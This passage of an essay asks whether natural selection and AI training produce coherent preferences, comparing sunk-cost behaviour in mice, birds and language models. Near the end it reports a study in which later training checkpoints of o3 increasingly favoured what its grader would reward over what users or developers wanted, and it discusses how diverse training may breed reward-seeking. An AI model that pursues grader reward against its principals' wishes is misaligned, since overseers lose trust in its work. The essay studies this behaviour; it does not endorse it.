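Wentworth uses the construction to argue that an agent can depend on its past without wasting anything. He compares such an agent to a committee whose members can each veto any change. If one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Nobody can take money from the committee by trading with it in circles, yet no single utility function over toppings describes its choices. Wentworth adds that selection usually neither favors nor penalizes path dependence itself.

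In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker objects that an optimizing system has an obvious reason to avoid path-dependent preferences, because they can make it pass up gains. Suppose a two-member committee is offered a deal that gives one member 3 points and takes 1 from the other, and then a second deal that does the reverse. The member who would lose points vetoes each deal, so the committee gains nothing, although accepting both would have left each member 2 points better off. Selection can act on a loss like this even if path dependence is harmless in other cases.

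### What the added variable changes

The formula for expected utility helps to sort out which variables matter. With a state s, it becomes

EU(act, s) = p(o₁ | act, s)u(o₁) + p(o₂ | act, s)u(o₂) + …

where p(o₁ | act, s) is the probability of outcome o₁ if the animal chooses that act in that state. An added variable can do any of the following:

- **Bodily condition changes the outcomes.** The same food takes a hungry bird's reserves from 1 to 2 and a well-fed bird's from 9 to 10. The hungry bird benefits more, but the square-root curve is the same for both.
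- **Information changes the probabilities.** In a habitat where long waits are usually about to end, a mouse that has waited longer can expect its food sooner. The value of a pellet and the cost of a second stay the same.
- **A record of past cost, or a value stored in the past, changes the utility.** For the mouse that dislikes abandoning a wait, leaving is worth less after 15 seconds than after 5, although the same food is available elsewhere with the same probability. Its utility is no longer u(o) but u(o, time spent).

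Hunger and information therefore leave a forward-looking outcome utility intact. A record of past cost doesn't, because it gives identical futures different values.

One variable can have more than one of these roles. In the simulated winter of Higginson and colleagues, a bird's energy reserves kept it alive and also indicated how plentiful food had recently been. Among simulated birds that always knew the current food supply, those with reserves below 30 on a scale of 0 to 100 foraged harder when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. Those with higher reserves foraged less when food was scarce, because they could survive until food became plentiful again. Since reserves can have both roles, giving a wild bird extra food might change both its condition and its expectations.

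Explanations that appeal to an animal's information are as easy to abuse as those that appeal to its memory, because a strange enough belief can make any choice look sensible. For example, someone could claim that a mouse stays because it believes that leaving after 15 seconds is dangerous. Such a belief needs some basis in what the mouse has experienced or in the conditions its ancestors faced.

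### What should count as state

Philosophers have a similar problem with human choices. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered a small and a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one when a large slice is also offered. This looks inconsistent, because adding a large slice shouldn't make the medium slice preferable to the small one. But if the options are described as "the largest slice" and "the next largest", the guest takes the next largest both times, out of politeness. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that decision theory becomes empty if there are no limits on such redescriptions.

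Baccelli and Mongin review three proposed limits on when two outcomes can count as different. John Broome requires that it could be rational to prefer one to the other. A second principle, drawn from the work of James Dreier, requires that the agent actually prefer one, and a third, drawn from Philip Pettit, requires that the outcomes differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Dreier objects to Broome's principle because an unusual preference might make someone's choices rational without being their reason for choosing. Baccelli and Mongin consider the second principle the best of the three, but they point out that an actual preference can be hard to establish even by asking people. It is harder still to establish in starlings, which can't be asked.

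Their more basic complaint is that redescription usually saves a rule of rational choice only by making the rule no longer apply, whereas a good redescription would make the puzzling choice follow from the rule. The same complaint applies to the waiting mouse. If we say it is in a different state after 15 seconds, we can no longer compare its two choices, but we haven't explained why it stays after the longer wait and not the shorter one.

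Behavioral ecologists use a narrower idea of state. In *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, Dingemanse and Wolf (2010) define it as the features of an organism that affect the balance of costs and benefits of its actions. They recommend changing the state experimentally to see whether behavior changes as predicted. Their definition can include past experience. In one model they review, an animal that has responded to changes in its surroundings before can do so again at lower cost or with greater benefit, which gives it a forward-looking reason to keep responding.

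These ideas suggest three criteria for a variable that someone uses to defend an animal's choices as forward-looking:

1. Researchers can measure or manipulate it separately from the choices it is supposed to explain.
2. It predicts choices that researchers didn't use to identify it.
3. It changes what the animal can expect to gain or lose from a given act.

The words "from a given act" are necessary because a memory of waiting may affect how much a mouse eats by making it stay. But the memory doesn't change what the mouse would get by staying or by leaving.

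| Proposed variable | Separate measurement or control? | Predicts new choices? | Changes what an act yields? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy reserves | Yes, through feeding | Yes | Yes |
| Expected length of the wait | Yes, through training | Yes | Yes, if the clue is reliable |
| Willingness to wait, in Ott and colleagues' model | Not yet | Only roughly | Only if it reflects hunger or information |
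| Value stored while hungry | Yes, through training | Yes | No, if the food sources are equal |
| Time already waited, when a tone gives the time left | Yes, with a clock | Possibly | No |
| "Whatever state makes it do this" | No | No | No |

Energy reserves meet all three criteria. Schuck-Paim and colleagues controlled the starlings' food intake, and the apparent inconsistency appeared or disappeared as hunger predicted.

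A variable can be real and still fail the third criterion. *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal* reports recordings from 70 dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons responded more strongly to a reward cue when the monkey had already incurred a higher cost (p < 0.001). Researchers can therefore detect a trace of past cost in the brain without relying on the animal's choices. This makes it more plausible that past costs influence behavior, but it doesn't show that the influence is forward-looking.

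Feelings are a harder case because a mouse that abandons a long wait might feel bad afterward, and that feeling is a future outcome. Some philosophers defend the usual choices in the Allais paradox this way, by redescribing the outcome "nothing" as "nothing, with regret". Baccelli and Mongin object that this leaves out other regrets, since a person who takes the certain prize may also regret missing the larger one. A mouse might likewise regret staying if there was better food nearby. Anyone who explains the mouse's choice by regret has to establish which regret would be stronger before seeing what the mouse does.

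### Two equal food sources with different pasts

A hypothetical bird learned to peck a blue key when its reserves were 1 and a yellow key when they were 9. Both keys give one unit of food after 10 seconds, and the bird prefers blue.

Present hunger is easy to manipulate but can't explain the preference, because it changes the value of food from both keys equally.

Information might explain the bird's preference for blue. The bird has seen blue provide food when it was hungry, which may have seemed like a time of shortage, but it has never seen yellow do so. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that yellow is unreliable, meaning that it fails half the time in a shortage, and a 50% chance that yellow never fails. The researcher now lets the hungry bird use only the yellow key, which provides food ten times in a row. An unreliable key would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, so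 the bird should now put the chance that yellow is unreliable at about 0.1%. If its preference for blue was based on information, that preference should almost vanish.

A bird that divides stored value by delay would choose differently. On the square-root curve, it begins with values of 0.41 for blue and 0.16 for yellow. If each meal eaten while hungry moves yellow's value a tenth of the way toward 0.41, ten meals raise it only to about 0.33. The bird would still prefer blue, even if blue took 12 seconds and yellow took 10. If the researcher observed that choice, stored value would have met the first two criteria but would fail the third, because the bird waits 2 extra seconds for a key that adds no more to its reserves than the other.

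The bird is still coherent in a weak sense. It ranks every option by stored value divided by delay, so at any moment its preferences contain no loops that a trader could exploit. But its utility function is a history utility, because its preference depends on its past hunger. A defender could say that the bird just likes blue, as a mouse may like plain pellets, but the bird would prefer yellow if the researcher had swapped the colors during training.

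The best defense of the bird's choice is that its learning rule benefits it over a lifetime, as in the 2012 model by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston. *Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior* suggests a similar benefit from valuing rewards more after hard work, which may keep animals looking for food where it is scarce. Such a benefit would explain why the bird has the rule, but it wouldn't make the blue key the better choice.

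### When evolved behavior departs from rational choice

Huneman and Martens make a strong case that many evolved choices are more coherent than they look. They distinguish between what an animal picks and what it ends up with, and apply this to the model in which McNamara and colleagues found circular preferences. In one version, an animal has 20 units of time to feed and can choose among these foods:

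- a slow food that yields 20 units of energy and takes all the time
- a quick food that yields 18 in half the time, then disappears
- a snack that yields 8 in a quarter of the time and remains available

If only the slow and quick foods are present, the animal should take the slow one, for 20 units instead of 18. If the snack is there too, it should take the quick food and then two snacks, for 34 units. Adding the snack makes it switch from the slow food to the quick one, but its ranking of whole meals stays the same. It prefers 34 units to 32 (four snacks), 32 to 20, and 20 to 18. The switch therefore only seems to break the rule that a third option shouldn't reverse a preference between the other two. Redescribing the options as whole meals meets the third criterion, because the meals actually contain different amounts of food.

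Huneman and Martens accept that selection can produce inconsistent choices as by-products of useful rules, but they doubt there is any uncontroversial case of selection favoring inconsistency for its own sake.

The philosopher Samir Okasha makes the strongest case on the other side, which Jonathan Birch describes in his review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Okasha agrees that many apparent cases of irrationality disappear under a better description, such as one that counts benefits to relatives. But he argues that some would remain under any description, and uses an example from the economist Arthur Robson.

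Suppose animals inherit a preference for one of two gambles. Gamble A gives an animal 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and gamble B gives it 1 or 8 with equal probability. Any animal that prefers more offspring to fewer should choose A, however much it dislikes risk. But suppose a single coin toss decides the result for all the animals that choose A, as a harsh winter might, while each animal that chooses B gets its own toss. In a large population, those that choose B average 4.5 offspring in every generation.

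Over ten generations with five good tosses and five bad ones, the A lineage grows by a factor of

9⁵ × 1⁵ = 59,049

while the B lineage grows by a factor of

4.5¹⁰ ≈ 3.4 million

So selection favors the animals that choose the worse gamble. No utility function that depends only on an animal's own offspring, and rises with their number, can justify that choice. Okasha also builds a model in which the same pressure produces the preferences of the Allais paradox.

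Huneman and Martens discuss a similar case from Okasha's earlier work. An animal's choices there would fit the expected utility formula if it measured its success relative to the rest of the population. But it would have to know how common each type of animal was, which they find implausible. They conclude that such an animal isn't maximizing fitness, so its behavior doesn't show a conflict between maximizing fitness and choosing rationally. This preserves the connection between the two, but it doesn't help the coherence argument, which is about what selection produces, because selection in Okasha's example produces animals that choose the worse gamble.

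Birch describes the example as a conflict of interest between an animal and its genes. A gene with many bearers benefits when their luck is independent, much as an investor benefits from owning shares in many companies. The choice can therefore benefit the gene even though it is bad for the animal.

Birch also asks how often real animals can influence which kind of risk they face, and whether they respond to the difference. Robson and Larry Samuelson have speculated that people respond to it. People worry more about epidemics and plane crashes than about driving, perhaps because risks outside a person's control are more often shared. Birch thinks the idea deserves experiments, but shared risk is still unlikely to explain the behavior of a mouse waiting alone for a pellet.

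## Evidence from trained AI systems

Like natural selection, AI training is a strong optimization process, and the resulting systems are easier to experiment on than animals. Most of the relevant tests use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An experimenter can hold a language model's internal state equal much more easily than a starling's, because the model doesn't get hungry and can be restarted repeatedly from exactly the same point. How much its choices add to the evidence from animals depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

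### How training resembles selection, and how it differs

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

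The second stage resembles natural selection. A grader scores what the model produces without direct access to its preferences, just as selection acts on what an animal does. In both cases, success strengthens the rule behind a choice as well as the choice itself. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an account of such rules as computations inside an AI that influence its actions and gain or lose influence through selection. One example is a habit of grabbing anything that looks like trash when it appears in the middle of the AI's view. A robot with that habit could score well at cleaning without any overall goal.

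The resemblance is close enough for researchers to borrow equations from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, whose simplest form is

change in average trait = Cov(success, trait) / average success

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task are careful and half are careless. Careful attempts succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. The model sticks with its first plan in 60% of careful attempts and 40% of careless ones, but this has no effect on success. It therefore sticks with its plan half the time overall, but in 56% of its successful attempts, because most of those were careful. If training simply copied the successful attempts, the habit would rise from 50% to 56% without having helped at all.

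*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same effect in a small simulation. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A sunk-cost bias could likewise spread in training or evolution because it accompanies something useful.

Selection relies on random mutations to produce improvements, while training calculates how to adjust all of a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make good attempts more likely. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen a better behavior if the model already produces it occasionally.

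A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much this matters. If a share π of attempts show some behavior, the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π), grows at a rate of about

2κηg·π(1 − π)

where g is how much better those attempts score and κη is a constant for the training method. In the simplest model of natural selection, the same quantity grows at a constant rate, however rare the variant is. The table applies both formulas to a behavior that starts out rare. It gives the time the behavior takes to reach 50%, as a multiple of the time it would take from 10%.

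| Starting share | Natural selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 76 |

So reinforcement learning is slow to spread a behavior the model rarely shows and, by the same formula, slow to remove the last traces of a flaw. *Beam Model Technical Report* used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

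Selection and training also differ in how much information they use. An animal's whole life provides roughly one result, its number of offspring, which depends on thousands of choices and a lot of luck. In the first stage of training, a model gets a correction for every word. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may have taken hundreds of steps. A model that wastes ten steps on a dead end and still passes gets the same score as one that wastes none, unless the grader penalizes wasted steps.

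The biggest difference is probably that language models start by learning from human writing, which contains many examples of people honoring sunk costs and many textbooks advising against it. A model's sunk-cost behavior may therefore be copied, in which case it isn't evidence of what optimization produces by itself. Later training won't necessarily erase what the model copied. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI alignment research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in reinforcement learning, which fit the pattern in the table.

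The tests are also too unfamiliar to animals and probably too familiar to language models. A starling in a laboratory faces colored keys that its ancestors never encountered, whereas a language model's training data probably included descriptions of the experiment and of what the subjects are supposed to do.

### Answering a described dilemma

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, designed a test with this second problem in mind. OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120B read a description of a project with poor prospects and chose whether to continue it. The description either included or omitted a sentence about money already invested. The test had 12 versions, which varied whether the scenario came from a textbook or was invented, whether the psychological effect was named, and whether the model was given an agreeable personality, a skeptical one or none.

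With 160 responses per version, the sentence about past investment did not change the rate of continuing in nine versions, and changed it by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. The comparable figure for people, which Bose took from earlier research, is about 35 points.

The model did imitate human subjects in another of Bose's experiments, so a general inability to do so can't explain why it showed no sunk-cost bias. In that experiment, it saw several others give the same wrong answer to an easy question. It never gave that answer when the instructions described an ordinary group task, but it did so 83.3% of the time when they said that this was a famous experiment on conformity. Naming the sunk-cost experiment did not make the model show the sunk-cost bias.

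But the project descriptions stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the right answer obvious. A bias changes a choice only if it is larger than the gap between the options, so if quitting is worth 10 points more than continuing, a reluctance to quit worth 1.5 points won't change the choice. A more sensitive test would first improve the project's prospects until the model continued about half the time, then add the sentence about past investment. Bose also cites a study of eight models that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects, so the result probably isn't specific to gpt-oss-120B.

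Broader surveys of bias add little here because they tend to combine sunk costs with other biases. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on judgment problems covering sunk costs, anchoring, base rates and a preference for the status quo. The bias triggers shifted the models' answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but this average doesn't show how much of the shift, if any, came from sunk costs.

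Huang and colleagues' method could still be useful. They located patterns of internal activity associated with each family of biases, then altered that activity and reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Applying the method to sunk costs alone would let researchers measure and manipulate an internal variable separately from the choices it is supposed to explain, which they have rarely managed with mice.

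In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic experiment on people who keep investing in a failing business. They ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the first study, the model or its predecessor had put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. The model then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. The table shows how much went to the division that had received the first investment.

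| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| Its predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in the original experiment were most likely to keep investing in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave slightly less to a failing division when it had made the first investment itself. This is evidence against the model needing to justify its own decisions. It is weaker evidence about sunk costs, because the first investment was always $10 million.

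In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, but it endorsed moving money away from a successful division 85.8% of the time and away from a failing one only 12.6% of the time. A simple weighing of costs and benefits doesn't explain that pattern, and the measure may not have captured what the researchers intended.

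In the other two studies, o4-mini appeared to keep putting money into a failing investment because of what had already been spent. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, 99.2% of the pairs favored the failing division, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. But the published figures for this study are inconsistent. The paper lists the average share going to one of the divisions as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, which would make the overall average about 0.73, but it reports 0.487. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 99.2% figure is hard to rely on.

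In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. On average, it gave that division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The options gave the executive a forward-looking, if selfish, reason to fund the division. The study had no comparison group in which the executive had the same options and worries but no past with the division, so it can't separate the effect of past commitment from concern about the future.

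### Persisting in a task

A model that gives good advice about a failing project might still persist too long with a failing project of its own. The mice in Restaurant Row were tested while they waited, so a model in the middle of a task is a better comparison than one giving advice.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about fictional worlds and a small collection of documents to search. One question asked which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. A chain of four documents led to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain led from the event's organizing committee to Meridian Analytics, a company irrelevant to the question.

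Before a model began, Xiao and Yu inserted ten fabricated searches into the record of its work. In one condition these searches followed the dead end, and in another they returned irrelevant documents, in a record of about the same length. In both conditions, the model then had 12 more actions. The researchers counted it as changing course if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

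The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model changed course, based on about 200 worlds per model. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which the models did all the searching themselves but the first five searches favored the dead end.

| Model | Changed course after irrelevant searches | Changed course after dead-end searches | Own searching: got past the first five | Changed course, of those |
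|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | 38.8 | 48.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | 21.5 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 62.5 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 99.5 | 85.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 49.5 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | 58.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 58.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 96.0 |
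| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | 24.4 | 79.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | 83.0 | 99.4 |

Eight of the nine models with fabricated histories changed course less often after a dead end, with effects ranging from 3.6 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect.

These comparisons keep the question, the documents and the remaining actions the same, and no model could drop out before the fabricated searches ended. However, the information differs between conditions. The dead-end record contains a trail of connected clues, which a model might follow because they look promising. The researchers also told the models to continue from where they had left off, which in this condition meant partway down the wrong trail.

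A further comparison suggests that the clues matter more than the effort. Xiao and Yu gave models the same dead-end steps as written notes, described either as the model's own work or as a previous assistant's. A model that persists because of the effort it has already made should persist more when the work is described as its own. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference, and for eight of them the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next, the model most affected by dead ends, changed course 8 points less often when the work was described as a previous assistant's, though this could be chance.

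The amount of past work had little consistent effect either. Qwen3-Next was already much less likely to change course after two dead-end steps, and the other models' likelihood of doing so fell slightly or not at all as the number of steps rose to ten.

Attrition bias was a problem again when the models did their own searching. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 trials got past the first five searches. The model changed course in 96% of those, which would make it one of the most flexible in the table, but in the other 175 it stopped searching too early to have a fair chance to change course. The column also has no comparison group that began with useful or irrelevant results, so we can't tell what effect the dead end had.

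Researchers could run a cleaner test by copying a model partway through a task, which they can't do with a mouse. They would give every copy the same findings and remaining budget, but tell some copies that the findings took 5 steps and others that they took 50. In the task they choose, the number of steps taken so far would need to be unrelated to the number remaining.

### Training runs that can't stop early

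*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found sunk-cost sensitivity in reinforcement learning itself. The paper describes the sunk-cost fallacy as inherent in standard methods for training simulated robots and maze runners. Here, the fallacy refers to an agent continuing each practice run, or episode, until it ends, even after getting stuck somewhere useless.

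Ordinary training code doesn't give the agent an option to quit, so it continues whether it has taken 5 steps or 500. A mouse locked in the wait zone would persist in the same way. The agent's persistence is inefficient, because it collects and learns from a lot of repetitive data, but it isn't sunk-cost sensitivity.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a program that estimates the future reward from the agent's present position and compares it with the median estimate at the same step of recent episodes. If the estimate is too low, the program ends the episode and starts another. The threshold for stopping is lower when the agent seems to be learning something new. For example, if the median estimate at step 40 is 50 and the present estimate is 45, the program would normally stop the episode. If the learning signal is twice as strong as usual, the threshold falls to 25 and the episode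 continues.

In mazes with long unproductive branches, agents trained this way learned faster than agents that had to finish every episode. The experiment shows that being able to quit improves training, but it does not show when an agent would quit if it made the decision itself.

The standard theory behind these agents actually leaves sunk costs out. It defines the value of an action as the expected total of the rewards still to come,

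Q = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Nothing already spent appears in the formula. If such an agent did develop a sunk-cost bias, it would be because the agent had learned these values badly, or because past spending happened to predict future rewards in training. Natural selection never gave mice a target so explicitly about the future.

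### Whether training makes models more coherent

If the coherence argument is right, incoherence should shrink as optimization gets stronger. Language models are useful for testing this because they come in many sizes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utility functions to their answers. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and a single utility function described their choices better, as the argument predicts. But the outcomes had no history attached, so the study couldn't have detected a sunk-cost bias, and models that answer a questionnaire consistently may not act consistently.

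*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, points the other way. It separates a model's errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define a model's "incoherence" as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. If the right answer is 100 and a model answers 88 and 92 on two attempts, its average is 90. The squared bias is 100 and the variance is 4, so variance makes up about 4% of the error. If the model instead answers 80 and 120, its average is right and all of its error is variance. They found that incoherence rose as models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, though not in all.

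This idea of coherence differs from the one in the argument about dominated strategies. A mouse that always stays too long after a 15-second wait would count as coherent, because its error is consistent and therefore a bias. A model could therefore become less of a "hot mess" while keeping a sunk-cost bias, or lose the bias and still be erratic. The results are still some evidence against the expectation that greater capability makes agents pursue goals reliably.

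The search experiment provides no evidence that more capable models are less affected by dead ends. Claude Opus 5 lost 15 points after a dead end, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 6.7. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5 points, and the faster Luna lost 3.6. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the stronger models may be no worse than the weaker ones.

Different models vary in size, data and training methods, so it is easier to isolate the effect of training by following one model as it trains. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it favored. Later versions favored the behavior the grader would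 reward more than earlier versions did.

So this training seems to have moved o3 toward pursuing one kind of result, high scores, across situations. This gives some support to the idea that optimization produces goal-directed agents, although siding with the grader more often is far from maximizing one consistent utility function. The effect may also depend on the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

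Variety in the training tasks might explain why such results differ. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is initially very rare. If 10,000 practice attempts are spread over 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets about 10, while a strategy that works on all of them still gets 10,000.

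Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, generalizes such arguments with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments.

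If that is right, it limits what we can infer about AI from animals. A species that has foraged in one kind of habitat for a million years could keep a rule such as "after a long wait, stay", while a model trained on thousands of different tasks would do better with a rule that estimates the time left. But varied training favors whatever strategy scores well on all the tasks. If graders reward finished tasks and ignore wasted steps, that strategy may be to never give up, and training would then make models more persistent than mice.
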